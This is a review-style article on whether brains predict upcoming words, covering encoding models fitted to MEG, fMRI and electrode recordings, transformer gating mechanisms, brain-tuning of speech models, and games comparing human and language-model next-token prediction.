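The earlier safeguards did not remove the problem. Deleting repeated word pairs left 4,110 of the podcast's 5,136 words, and random vectors still predicted the preceding sound. The researchers then removed from each vector everything that a linear regression could predict from the previous word's vector. The cleaned vectors no longer predicted earlier vectors, but they still predicted earlier sounds. This is because the cleaned vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, so a new regression can learn which sounds tend to come just before it, such as "Sherlock".

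A difference between two MEG datasets supports this account. In one, three people each listened to about ten hours of a Sherlock Holmes audiobook. In the other, 27 people listened to about an hour of computer-generated speech. In the first dataset, brain activity before a word was easier to predict when the word was predictable, and so was the sound before the word. Neither effect was reliable in the second dataset. The second dataset also has much less data per person, so this evidence is only suggestive.

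Even GPT-2's wrong guesses carry information about the words before them. Nobody said "ocean", but GPT-2 guessed it from "our story begins deep in the", so it probably carries more information about those words than a surprising word like "rainforest" does. The same goes for human guesses. A regression might therefore link "ocean" to the brain's response to the preceding words even if the brain predicted nothing. Testing whether the wrong guesses also predict the preceding sound would show how much of the result this explains.

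One peer reviewer asked whether learning these relations between words is just what prediction means. Schönmann and colleagues replied that representing a stimulus passively, as a spectrogram does, differs from generating an expectation about what comes next. This seems right. People surely learn that "Holmes" follows "Sherlock", but the analysis can't show whether they use that knowledge while listening.

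Another reviewer asked whether any prediction remains once these relations are accounted for. The researchers answered that this kind of analysis cannot fully account for them. They propose counting a signal before the word as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a passive system such as the sound. Their own MEG data failed this test, but MEG is much noisier than a sound file, so data from a brain that did predict could easily fail too. They suggest that electrode recordings might do better and stress that other evidence for prediction in language is unaffected.

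### Comparing activity before and after a word

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, used the same MEG audiobook data and the podcast recordings from electrodes to test whether the brain activates a word such as "monkey" before hearing it. They reasoned that if it does, brain activity before the word should resemble activity after it. They trained an encoding model on activity about 300 milliseconds after each word began, when the fit was best, and tested it on earlier moments. The model worked only in a window of at most 400 milliseconds shortly before the word, while models trained separately for each moment worked up to a second before.

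Goldstein and colleagues assigned words to training and test data at random, which risks data leakage. Azizpour and colleagues separated the training and test data in time and still found activity related to the upcoming word. Leakage therefore doesn't explain the early signal, but most of that signal doesn't look like an early version of the response to the word.

The remaining 400 milliseconds are harder to interpret. The overlap disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the earlier activity that they could predict from the later activity. But this procedure would remove a real prediction as well as an artifact, so the result doesn't show which of them produced the overlap. The brain's response to a word changes quickly after the word begins, and a model trained at one moment works poorly at others, so a prediction could take a form that doesn't resemble the response at 300 milliseconds.

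They also repeated the forecast test of Caucheteux and colleagues. Adding the next word to the regression improved the fit only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. The words came about 240 milliseconds apart, so the next word had already started by then. Adding previous words improved the fit from the moment the current word began. The brain was evidently still processing words it had heard, but the test showed no sign that it was predicting upcoming ones.

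fMRI may give a different result because it is so slow. In the story recordings, one image covers 1.5 seconds, or about four words. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the forecast window may help by capturing the general meaning of a passage, which changes little from one word to the next. That could still involve some prediction of meaning, but it would not be a prediction of particular words.

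### Features that serve many purposes

Besides the timing of brain signals, another argument for prediction is that the features best at predicting the next word also tend to be best at predicting brain activity. Antonello and Huth (2024) reproduced this pattern in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* but explained it differently.

One study collected 97 sets of features from language models, translation networks and programs that label properties such as parts of speech. It used them to build encoding models, which predict brain activity from features, for five people who had each listened to about five hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner. Feature sets that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.847.

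Next they measured how generally useful each set was. For each set, they compressed word vectors to 20 numbers, chosen to preserve what was relevant to that set, and tested how well these numbers predicted the other 96 sets. This measure of generality correlated with the fit to the brain at 0.864, statistically indistinguishable from the result for next-word prediction.

Finally, they measured how well each set predicted the internal features of a network that translates English into German. These scores had a correlation of 0.780 with the sets' fit to the brain. The reasoning behind the prediction argument would then imply that people translate English into German as they listen to it, but none of the participants spoke fluent German. A more sensible explanation is that translation, next-word prediction and understanding a story all require much of the same information about language.

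Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. Hidden states from later layers generally predict the next word better. If the brain represents such predictions, the last layer should explain something about brain activity that earlier layers don't. In the smallest GPT-2, the ninth of 12 layers predicted brain activity best. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained no additional activity anywhere in the cortex, but adding the ninth to the last did explain more.

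This is a weaker argument than the comparison with German. The ninth layer is already fairly good at predicting the next word, so it may contain most of the predictive information that fMRI could detect. The last layer also converts its information into a form suited to GPT-2's vocabulary, and there's no reason to expect that form in a brain.

A defender of predictive coding could also say that the brain predicts ideas instead of words. Antonello and Huth find this plausible but too vague to test until someone specifies what would count against it. They accept that fMRI may be too coarse to detect word predictions, and they do not present their results as evidence against predictive coding. They claim, persuasively given the German result, that encoding models would fit about as well whether or not the brain predicts, so a good fit does little to support either view.

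### Why a linear fit cannot identify an algorithm

The difficulty goes beyond prediction, because a linear fit is insensitive to how a system arrived at its information. This is easy to show with the encoding model's prediction, XW, which multiplies the hidden states X by the fitted weights W. Let Q be any rotation, an operation that mixes the numbers in each hidden state without losing information. If we replace X with XQ, then the weights QᵀW give exactly the same predictions:

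(XQ)(QᵀW) = XW

The rotation does not change the overall size of the weights either, so the penalty in ridge regression stays the same. A network whose units were all mixed by the rotation would therefore get the same score as the original, even though no unit had the same function in both.

Two systems can represent the same quantity but compute it differently. For example, two programs might count the words in a story as they read it. One adds 1 to a running total at each word and stores nothing else. The other stores all the text it has read and recounts it after each word. After the 57th word, both contain the number 57, and a regression could predict either program's count perfectly from the other's. Telling the programs apart would require interfering with them. Deleting the tenth word from memory would lower the second program's count by one, but the first program has no stored word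 to delete.

Transformers resemble the second program because they use attention to go back to earlier positions. Older recurrent networks also fit brain recordings, but they resemble the first program because they carry a running summary from word to word. Tosato and colleagues point out that the brain constantly updates its internal state and has extensive feedback connections, while a standard transformer passes information only forward through its layers and has a fixed context length. Goldstein and colleagues say that the brain probably implements their three principles differently, since it takes in words one after another while transformers process them in parallel.

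A failed linear fit can still count against a theory. If a set of features captures sentence structure but reliably fails to predict activity in some area, that area probably doesn't represent sentence structure in the same form. But many different algorithms could be consistent with a successful fit. In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann's results, Antonello (2026) calls for experiments that test causes directly. Tosato and colleagues suggest making the same controlled changes to the input of a model and a person, and comparing how the internal activity of each responds.

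### Gates for working memory

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) is an example of a comparison of mechanisms. It concerns working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind and use them. According to an influential theory, circuits linking the frontal cortex with the deeper basal ganglia and thalamus control working memory through two kinds of gate. An input gate determines whether new information enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate determines which stored item a person uses at a given moment.

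The researchers adapted a task that neuroscientists use to study these gates. It has two memory slots, each holding one symbol. At every step, the network receives a slot, a symbol, and an instruction to store or ignore. It must output "same" or "different", depending on whether the symbol matches the one in that slot. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. Suppose slot 0 holds a 4 and the network receives "store, slot 0, 5". The correct output is "different", and slot 0 now holds a 5. If "ignore, slot 0, 7" comes next, the correct output is again "different", but slot 0 still holds the 5.

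They trained a tiny transformer, with two layers of two attention heads each, on 100,000 sequences of such steps. It correctly answered every question in new sequences. The best shortcut they tried, checking whether the symbol had ever been stored in that slot, was right 80 percent of the time.

They examined the network's attention to see how it did this. Each position in a transformer produces a key, which works like a label; a value, which is the information it can pass on; and a query, which determines which labels it matches. In the trained network, steps marked "store" received 87 percent of the second layer's attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4 percent. Steps whose slot matched the one in question received 92.5 percent.

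The researchers then changed one "store" to "ignore" in a sequence, ran the network on it, and copied only the affected keys into a run on the original sequence. Attention moved away from that step in every case. Changing the slot in the keys had a similar effect, and changing it in the query made the network look up the other slot. The keys therefore acted as an input gate and the queries as an output gate, though nobody had built gates into the network. In Brown University's *Carney researchers show that large language models can reproduce mechanisms*, Ellie Pavlick, one of the researchers, said she found this striking because the network could have used strategies that no person could, such as memorizing everything verbatim.

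This is better evidence about an algorithm than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed specific parts of the network and saw the expected effects. But they compared the network with a theory of the brain and used no brain recordings. The network was also far smaller than a language model and learned only this one task, from 6 million training examples, counting repetitions.

The mechanisms also differ. In the theory, a closed input gate keeps information out of working memory, whereas in the transformer an ignored symbol stays in the context with a key that later queries don't match. Both mechanisms give the same answers on this task, but a transformer can keep many more symbols available than a person can. Traylor and colleagues say this makes transformers poor models of how people process sequences.

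They also trained more networks on the task and found that those with clearer signs of gating performed better. Earlier work found the same in networks designed to imitate the brain's gating circuits.

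## Whether models that resemble the brain more perform better

The language models whose hidden states best predict brain activity might also be the best at predicting text, judging grammar or answering questions, which would match the pattern in the small gating networks. Researchers have tested this by comparing many existing models, and by changing how well a single model predicts brain activity and then testing it on other tasks.

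### Forty-three models compared

Fedorenko's team made the first large comparison in *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). They tested 43 models, from simple word vectors such as GloVe to recurrent networks and transformers. They used each model to predict the three sets of brain recordings that Hadidi's team later reanalyzed, which covered passages, sentences and stories. A model's score was the correlation for its best layer, divided by the noise ceiling. GPT-2 XL did best overall, reaching nearly 100 percent of the ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32 percent for the stories.

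The researchers then measured how well each model predicts the next word. Some of the models were built for other purposes, so they froze every model and trained a new linear readout on its last layer, using Wikipedia articles. Models that predicted better, as measured by lower perplexity, tended to have higher brain alignment. The correlation was 0.44, so next-word prediction accounted for about a fifth of the variation in alignment. The correlation was significant for the passages and the stories separately, but not for the sentences. Models that predicted words better also predicted people's reading times better.

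For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues tested the models on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE scores did not correlate with brain alignment. They concluded that prediction has a special role and that the brain's language system is probably optimized for it.

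The GLUE result is limited because the researchers again trained only a linear readout. A model could contain the information needed to tell whether one sentence follows from another, but in a form that a linear readout cannot use. Its score would then understate what it could do with further training. The models also differed in size, design and training text, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of prediction. Schrimpf and colleagues say that retraining many models from scratch on different tasks might isolate it, but that this was too expensive.

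In the reanalysis, the correlation between brain alignment and next-word prediction depended on two sets of word vectors that ignore context. Hadidi and colleagues took the original perplexity scores for 36 of the models and recalculated brain alignment, this time holding out whole passages, sentences or stories. The correlation was significant in each dataset when they included all 36, but it was no longer significant among the 34 that use context. The two sets of word vectors are bad at predicting both words and brain activity, and two points far from the rest can create a correlation by themselves.

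A model's rank on one dataset was also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Among the models that use context, Hadidi and colleagues found a significant correlation between datasets in only one of nine comparisons. If some of these models were more brain-like in general, they should do better on all three datasets. But the datasets may be too small and noisy to rank models with similar scores.

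Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three datasets and say that results from others are mixed but lean positive. Caucheteux and King kept neighboring sentences together when they split their data, and they tested their networks at 100 stages of training. The correlation between brain alignment and top-1 accuracy (the share of words a network guesses correctly) was 0.57 in fMRI and 0.77 in MEG. Antonello and Huth's comparison of feature sets also suggests a positive relationship.

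Both comparisons include very weak predictors, such as networks that have barely begun training and programs that only label parts of speech. They are good evidence that a model that has learned a lot about language fits the brain better than one that has learned almost nothing. They don't establish whether the best of several capable models also fits the brain best.

### Larger models

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, compared different sizes of Meta's OPT model using fMRI recordings of three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts. The correlation with brain activity rose by about 15 percent from the model with 125 million parameters, or adjustable weights, to the one with 30 billion. It was no higher for the two largest models, which have 66 billion and 175 billion parameters.

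The researchers suspect that this plateau comes from the regression. Larger models have longer hidden states, and the regression uses four delayed copies of each. It therefore had 28,672 weights to estimate for the 30-billion-parameter model and 36,864 for the 66-billion-parameter model, but only about 33,000 brain images to estimate them from. The amount of brain data mattered far more than the size of the model. With the smallest model, using ten times as many stories more than doubled the correlation.

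In electrode recordings from epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast, the fit similarly improves up to about 7 billion parameters and then levels off, although perplexity on the podcast keeps falling. The improvement also appears when researchers compress every model's hidden states to 50 numbers, so larger models don't fit better merely because their hidden states are longer. The largest models may have learned rare constructions that hardly occur in half an hour of speech, in which case these recordings could not show whether the brain represents them.

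### The plateau during training

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, examined both model size and the amount of training text using Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They tested eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens.

The researchers used only 128 units from each model so that larger models wouldn't benefit from their longer hidden states. They chose the units by comparing responses to sentences and nonwords, the same test neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. They then used these units to predict recordings from five brain datasets and tested the predictions on new topics or stories, or on separate segments where a dataset had only two stories.

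Alignment hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens. It then rose steeply and peaked between 2 billion and 8 billion tokens, after less than 3 percent of the training text. For the rest of training it stayed level or declined, in both small and large models.

The researchers compared this curve with two kinds of ability. The first, which they call formal competence, is knowledge of linguistic rules. Most of the test items for it were pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model passed an item if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The second, functional competence, is the use of language to deal with the world. Six benchmarks tested it with science questions and problems about physical, social and everyday situations.

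Grammar scores and brain alignment both leveled off early, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving. Brain alignment followed grammar scores significantly more closely than it followed knowledge and reasoning scores. It also correlated with next-token prediction until about 2 billion training tokens. After that, the correlation faded and the models' fit to human reading times declined.

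The researchers followed the plateau much further with a later model, SmolLM2. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens of training, its average alignment varied between 0.47 and 0.54 of the noise ceiling with no steady rise, while its average score for knowledge and reasoning rose from 0.52 to 0.57.

AlKhamissi and colleagues think the curves differ because the language network mainly handles grammar and the way words combine, while other parts of the brain handle knowledge and reasoning. This would also reconcile the early trend with the plateau. A model first learns which words go together and how sentences are built, which helps it predict both text and the language network's activity. Later it lowers its perplexity by learning things such as which city a company is based in or how recipe websites are laid out, which helps it predict text but not the language network's activity. A comparison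 that includes weak models would then show a strong correlation, and one limited to capable models would show little or none.

The recordings may also be too crude to show the later improvement. In three of the five datasets, position, word count and simple word vectors accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's success. SmolLM2 scored around 100 percent of the ceiling on the passages, which left little room to improve, and at most 5 percent on one of the story datasets, where a small improvement would be hard to detect. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest studying brain areas outside the language network, such as the multiple demand network. If alignment there kept rising as a model's reasoning improved, their explanation would look much stronger.

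They also found that larger models did not align better with the brain. With 128 units from each model, average alignment fell slightly from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the results for OPT and for the electrode recordings. One possible reason is that 128 units are a much smaller share of a large model than of a small one, so the method may leave out more of the information in a large model. But using more units barely changed the ranking, which counts against this explanation.

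Models can become much better at reasoning without any measurable gain in brain alignment. In brain scans of people playing video games, the model that plays better does not predict brain activity better.

### Training speech models on brain recordings

Correlations across models can't show whether resembling the brain makes a model perform better. A more direct test is to increase a model's resemblance to the brain and measure whether its performance changes. In brain-tuning, researchers continue training a model with brain recordings as the target, which changes the model's weights as well as the readout that predicts the recordings.

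Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, did this with three transformers that process speech: Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that takes in sound. Each had about 90 million parameters. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who each listened to 27 stories, 6.4 hours in all. The researchers tuned a separate copy of each model for each person, using 24 stories for training, two to decide when to stop, and one for testing.

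Brain-tuning raised alignment in language areas by about 30 percent for Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but not significantly for Whisper. None of the models improved significantly in the primary auditory areas. In the language areas, all three came to rely less on simple properties of sound. The researchers showed this by using regression to remove what those properties could predict from the hidden states, then measuring how far alignment fell.

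They also tested the models on six tasks that involved no brain data:

- transcribing speech
- identifying which speech sounds a clip contains
- recognizing single words
- telling apart three types of sentence in a speech collection
- matching a request such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to one of 46 actions
- recognizing a speaker's emotion

The brain-tuned models did better than the originals on every task tested except emotion recognition, where one improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The brain-tuned HuBERT performed nearly as well as an ordinary HuBERT with more than three times as many parameters (320 million). The stories used for brain-tuning amounted to less than 0.7 percent of the audio in HuBERT's original training.

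The improvement might have come from extra training of any kind, so the researchers tried several alternatives to brain-tuning. Further training of Wav2vec 2.0 on the same stories, without the brain recordings, made almost no difference. Pairing the audio with brain recordings from the wrong parts of the stories generally made the models worse. Training the models to predict the hidden states of a larger Whisper model helped somewhat, but generally less than brain-tuning did.

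The researchers also trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict the hidden states of Llama 2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, instead of brain recordings. This version did slightly better than the brain-tuned one at identifying speech sounds and sentence types, the two tasks on which brain-tuning had helped most. The brain recordings evidently contained useful information about language, but a text model could supply information that was at least as useful for these tasks, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on anything unique to brains.

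Moussa and colleagues interpret the gains as better understanding of meaning. The improvement in matching requests to actions supports this, but identifying speech sounds does not obviously require understanding, and neither does telling apart sentence types that were designed to cover different sounds and dialects. They count these two tasks as tests of meaning because training on text models improved performance on them. But text models also encode a lot about spelling and common word sequences, which could help a network recognize sounds without understanding the speech.

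Whisper's task scores improved substantially even though its overall alignment with language areas did not, which further complicates the link between alignment and performance. It had started close to chance on several tasks, so it had plenty of room to improve. Its reduced reliance on simple sounds might explain the improvement, but most comparisons of models use total alignment, which would not have shown that reduction.

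The gains from brain-tuning shrank when the researchers used larger models or less brain data. They might disappear in a much larger model, but it would be hard to say why. The scanner produced only 11,543 images per person, which may be too few for a large model to learn anything from, or the model may already have learned the same things from ordinary data. A null result would be more informative if brain-tuning clearly improved the prediction of new recordings but had no effect on task performance. That would suggest that the added resemblance to the brain was irrelevant to those tasks.

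Other brain-tuning research aims to predict brain activity better, not to improve the model at other tasks. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* reports that the adjusted network carried over to other people and another instrument. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) has the same aim, and *RABBiT* (2026) uses brain-tuning to predict brain responses to speech with few or no training examples.

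### Making a model less like the brain

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made text models worse at predicting brain activity while trying to keep them just as good at predicting words. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The fMRI recordings came from eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who had read 11 stories from a radio show.

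The training combined two goals:

L = 0.1 · L_text + 10 · L_brain

L_text is the usual loss for predicting words. L_brain is the negative of the squared correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity, so it is low when the predictions are good. A readout attached to the last layer is trained to minimize L_brain. The transformer's weights receive this part of the training signal with its sign reversed, so they change in ways that make brain activity harder for the readout to predict. Without the squaring, the transformer could meet this objective by making every prediction the exact opposite of the recording, while still containing all the information needed to predict it.

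For comparison, the researchers put other copies through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order, and these copies kept their brain alignment. They then compared only pairs in which alignment had clearly fallen but word prediction on held-out text did not differ significantly. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings, they found such a pair for six of the eight participants.

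The models lost much of their resemblance to the brain without getting detectably worse at next-token prediction. The test text was short, so the test could have missed a small decline, but a large part of the resemblance seems unnecessary for this task.

Other abilities did get worse. Merlin and Toneva trained simple classifiers to extract linguistic information from the hidden states, using more than 200 datasets on grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. Overall, the less brain-like models lost to the comparison models more often than they won, most clearly on grammar and meaning. The effect was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the procedure had removed less of the alignment. These scores count how often one model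 significantly beat the other, so they don't measure the size of the losses.

The researchers also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models outperformed the other retrained models in every area of language, and they outperformed the originals, particularly on grammar and meaning.

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but it seems safer to conclude only that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with information about grammar and meaning. Their procedure removes whatever information in the hidden states helps predict brain activity, which earlier encoding studies suggest includes grammar and meaning. They then use classifiers to detect grammar and meaning in what is left. The overlap would lower the classifiers' scores whether or not resembling the brain has any value of its own.

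The scrambled recordings can't settle this, because they give the procedure no real information about language to remove. A stronger comparison would remove information that predicts another system that processes language, such as Antonello and Huth's English-to-German translation network. If this hurt performance as much as removing the information that predicts brain recordings, the brain would again be one of several sources of the same useful features.

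### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train a model to behave more like people and then check whether it resembles the brain more. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama that they trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models. Its hidden states also predicted human brain activity better than those of the original Llama, although its training included no brain recordings.

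Centaur was trained to predict what people would do, including their mistakes. If 40 percent of participants pick the worse of two gambles, a model that predicts them perfectly gives that gamble a probability of 40 percent, even though the best strategy is never to pick it. Centaur's closer match to the brain therefore came with greater skill at predicting people, which is different from being better at the tasks those people were doing.

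## People against language models at guessing the next token

In the podcast game, people and language models both guessed the text of a single transcript. Shlegeris and colleagues wanted to compare them on the kind of text that language models train on, so they built two online games from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. One game measured top-1 accuracy, or how often a player's first guess was right, and the other estimated perplexity.

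### Guessing one token at a time

In the accuracy game, each player worked through a random passage, entering the token that seemed most likely to come next and then seeing the correct one before guessing the next. The website rejected guesses that weren't in the models' vocabulary. The 60 players were staff and advisors of Redwood Research, the AI safety lab where the project began, and members of a Facebook group. All earned $30 an hour.

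The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. The 38 people who made at least 50 guesses averaged 30 percent. GPT-3, a model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters, got 56 percent on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is about 1,400 times smaller, also beat every player. These scores exclude the 6.3 percent of cases in which the correct token was an invisible one, such as a line break, because players could not enter it.

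Practice did not help much. Seven people each made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had trained on the test pages. The researchers checked this with the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo. GPT-Neo-125M guessed 48.1 percent of tokens correctly in passages it had trained on and 48.3 percent in passages it hadn't. Two larger models showed no meaningful difference either, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

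The choice of unit matters more. A player may be sure that the next word is a particular surname but not know how the vocabulary splits it into tokens, and a guess that is one letter too long counts as wrong. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only tokens that are whole words, which make up 62 percent of the text, and the gap between people and models narrowed considerably.

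This could mean that players lost many points to unfamiliar tokens. But the filter also removes many rare names, which a model trained on millions of web pages may predict better than any person can. People may also be better at ordinary words. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. The whole-word scores still seem fairer for comparing knowledge of language, since nobody learns GPT-2's token vocabulary by reading.

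### From comparisons to probabilities

Top-1 accuracy measures only whether the first guess is right. Suppose two people both guess "coffee" and the next word is "tea". One of them thought "tea" was almost as likely, and the other had never considered it. They get the same accuracy score, but the first person made the better prediction and would have a lower perplexity.

A language model's perplexity is easy to calculate because the model gives every token a probability. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word of a text. Researchers can estimate probabilities by pooling many people's guesses, but a word that no one guessed would get a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal. Oh and Linzen (2026), in a review of research on human prediction, note that a guessing task like this would need many millions of participants to measure very small probabilities.

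This difficulty led to at least one misleading figure, a 2020 presentation's claim that people have a perplexity of 12, much better than GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. That study fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond the data to estimate human perplexity.

In their own method, players saw up to 120 tokens from the start of a web page, followed by two candidates for the next token. One candidate was the true next token and the other came from GPT-2-small, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Players rated the probability that a given candidate was the true one as 1 percent, 99 percent, or a multiple of ten in between. Of the 54 participants, 19 finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80, which gave 1,640 comparisons.

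To turn comparisons into a probability, let y be the token that came next and h(y) the probability people gave it. For any other token x, let r(x, y) be h(x) / h(y), the number of times likelier people think x is. A player who gives x a 75 percent chance against y implies a ratio of 3. Since the probabilities of all tokens sum to one, adding up the ratios over the whole vocabulary gives 1 / h(y), and so

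h(y) = 1 / Σ_x r(x, y)

This would still take about 50,000 comparisons per item. Most of the sum, however, comes from a few likely tokens. Importance sampling is a way to estimate a long sum from a small number of its terms, by choosing the large ones more often and then correcting for that choice. Here GPT-2-small does the choosing. If g(x) is the probability it gives to token x, and it draws n tokens at random according to these probabilities, then

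1 / h(y) ≈ (1/n) Σ_drawn r(x, y) / g(x)

Dividing by g(x) corrects for how often GPT-2-small draws each token. Otherwise, a token drawn ten times as often as another would count ten times as much.

The researchers then multiplied both sides by g(y):

g(y) / h(y) ≈ (1/n) Σ_drawn [g(y) / g(x)] · r(x, y)

This version needs fewer draws. If people and GPT-2-small agreed perfectly, every term in the sum would equal 1, and a single draw would give the exact answer.

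The logarithm of g(y) / h(y) is the number of bits by which people's surprisal exceeds GPT-2-small's. Averaging it over N items gives the difference between the two average surprisals, L_h for people and L_G for GPT-2-small:

L_h − L_G ≈ (1/N) Σ_items log₂ { (1/n) Σ_drawn [g(y) / g(x)] · r(x, y) }

L_G can be read off the model directly. Adding it gives L_h, and people's perplexity is 2 to the power of L_h.

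### A small example

Imagine a language with only three tokens that could follow "She filled the pot and made some". The word that came next was "tea".

| Token x | People, h(x) | GPT-2-small, g(x) | r(x, tea) | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| tea | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| soup | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |

The researcher wants to find people's probability for "tea" but does not know the second column. Suppose GPT-2-small draws "coffee" five times, "tea" four times and "soup" once. The average term is (5 × 2.4 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 2. People therefore gave "tea" a probability of 0.2, half of what GPT-2-small gave it, so their surprisal was one bit higher.

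If the draws had been six of "coffee", four of "tea" and none of "soup", the average would have been 1.84, and the estimate for "tea" would have risen to about 0.22. This error can be larger with a real vocabulary, because people may consider a token quite likely even though GPT-2-small hardly ever produces it, and the sum will usually miss that token. The method then overestimates the probability people give to the correct token, which makes their perplexity look too low.

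Shlegeris and colleagues measured this error by testing other language models in place of people. For a tiny network with 14 million parameters, the method understated the average surprisal by as much as 0.5 bits, even with about 40 draws per item, and the human data had only about ten. They accepted the error because the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit, and because the error makes people look better at the task than they are.

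### The scoring rule

The players knew that one of the two candidates came from a language model, and a clever player could exploit this. For example, a player might think "coffee" is three times as likely as "soup" to follow the sentence. But GPT-2-small often generates "coffee" and rarely generates "soup", so the appearance of "soup" as a candidate suggests that it came from the real text.

With the numbers in the table, the chance that "coffee" is real and GPT-2-small wrote "soup" is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The clue therefore makes "soup" the best guess, and a player who wanted to be right would give "coffee" only 37.5 percent. If players believed that GPT-2-small wrote exactly like the web, they would answer 50 percent every time, and the researchers would learn nothing about their predictions.

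The solution was to pay more for being right about tokens that GPT-2-small finds likely. If a player gives x a probability of p, the reward is

g(x) · log p, if x was the true token
g(y) · log(1 − p), if y was the true token

In the example, the case where "coffee" is real now has a weight of 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03, and the case where "soup" is real has 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01. The weights are in the three-to-one ratio the researchers want, so the player earns the most on average by answering 75 percent. The same cancellation happens whatever the player believes about GPT-2-small.

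The method works only if players respond to the incentive. The website adjusted the scores so that an answer of 50 percent always earned zero, and told players to imagine that the wrong candidate had been picked at random from all other tokens. Some players still found the scoring hard to understand. Shlegeris and colleagues call the assumption that people played optimally questionable.

### The cost of poor calibration

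A predictor is well calibrated if events it gives a 90 percent probability happen 90 percent of the time. Perplexity is very sensitive to calibration. Suppose a predictor gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 to three tokens that came next. The surprisals are 1, 2 and 6.6 bits, their average is 3.2 bits, and the perplexity is about 9.3. The last token accounts for more than two thirds of the total surprisal. If the predictor had given that token 0.1 instead of 0.01, the perplexity would have been 4.3.

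The comparison game penalizes extreme answers even more heavily. On an item with ten comparisons where GPT-2-small assigns all the candidates equal probability and every player also rates them equally likely, every term in the sum is 1, so people match GPT-2-small. If one player instead clicks 99 percent for the wrong token, that term becomes 99, the average becomes 10.8, and people's estimated surprisal on the item goes up by 3.4 bits. Clicking 99 percent for the right token would lower it by only 0.15 bits. Careless clicks in opposite directions therefore don't cancel out, and they make people look like worse predictors than they are.

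Honest disagreement has the same effect. The method combines answers from different people as if they all had the same probabilities in mind. If half the players think "coffee" is nine times as likely as "tea" and the other half think the opposite, the group is evenly split. But the average of 9 and 1/9 is about 4.6, so the calculation treats the group as if it strongly favored "coffee". If "tea" came next, the method would overestimate people's perplexity.

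The researchers tested the effect of the buttons by rounding the models' answers to the same eleven values, then tried rounding to only five values and only three. Coarser rounding made the models' perplexity much worse but hardly changed people's. Much of the models' advantage evidently came from fine detail that the players' answers mostly lacked.

People's estimated perplexity was nonetheless higher than the models'. It was still higher when the researchers repeatedly left out a random half of the players, so a few bad players weren't responsible. It was also higher on the 84 of 120 items whose correct token was a whole word. But 120 items is a small sample for a quantity that varies so much from token to token. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people's perplexity is probably high, that nobody has a good way to measure it precisely, and that part of the gap reflects difficulty with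 stating probabilities. The accuracy game is stronger evidence because it didn't require players to state probabilities.

### How small a model beats people

The researchers became more cautious over time. They first reported the games in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, an online post by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence. In it, people had worse perplexity than even a two-layer toy network, and GPT-3's accuracy was 49 percent, not 56. The post also mentioned one player who had beaten a 125-million-parameter model, but that person had made only 70 guesses, so luck could have moved the score by ten points.

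The revised paper is inconsistent about the smallest model that beats people. In the abstract, the researchers say people do worse than "relatively small" models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B or GPT-2-large. In the discussion, they say the results suggest people are worse than models the size of GPT-2-small, but that some people might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice.

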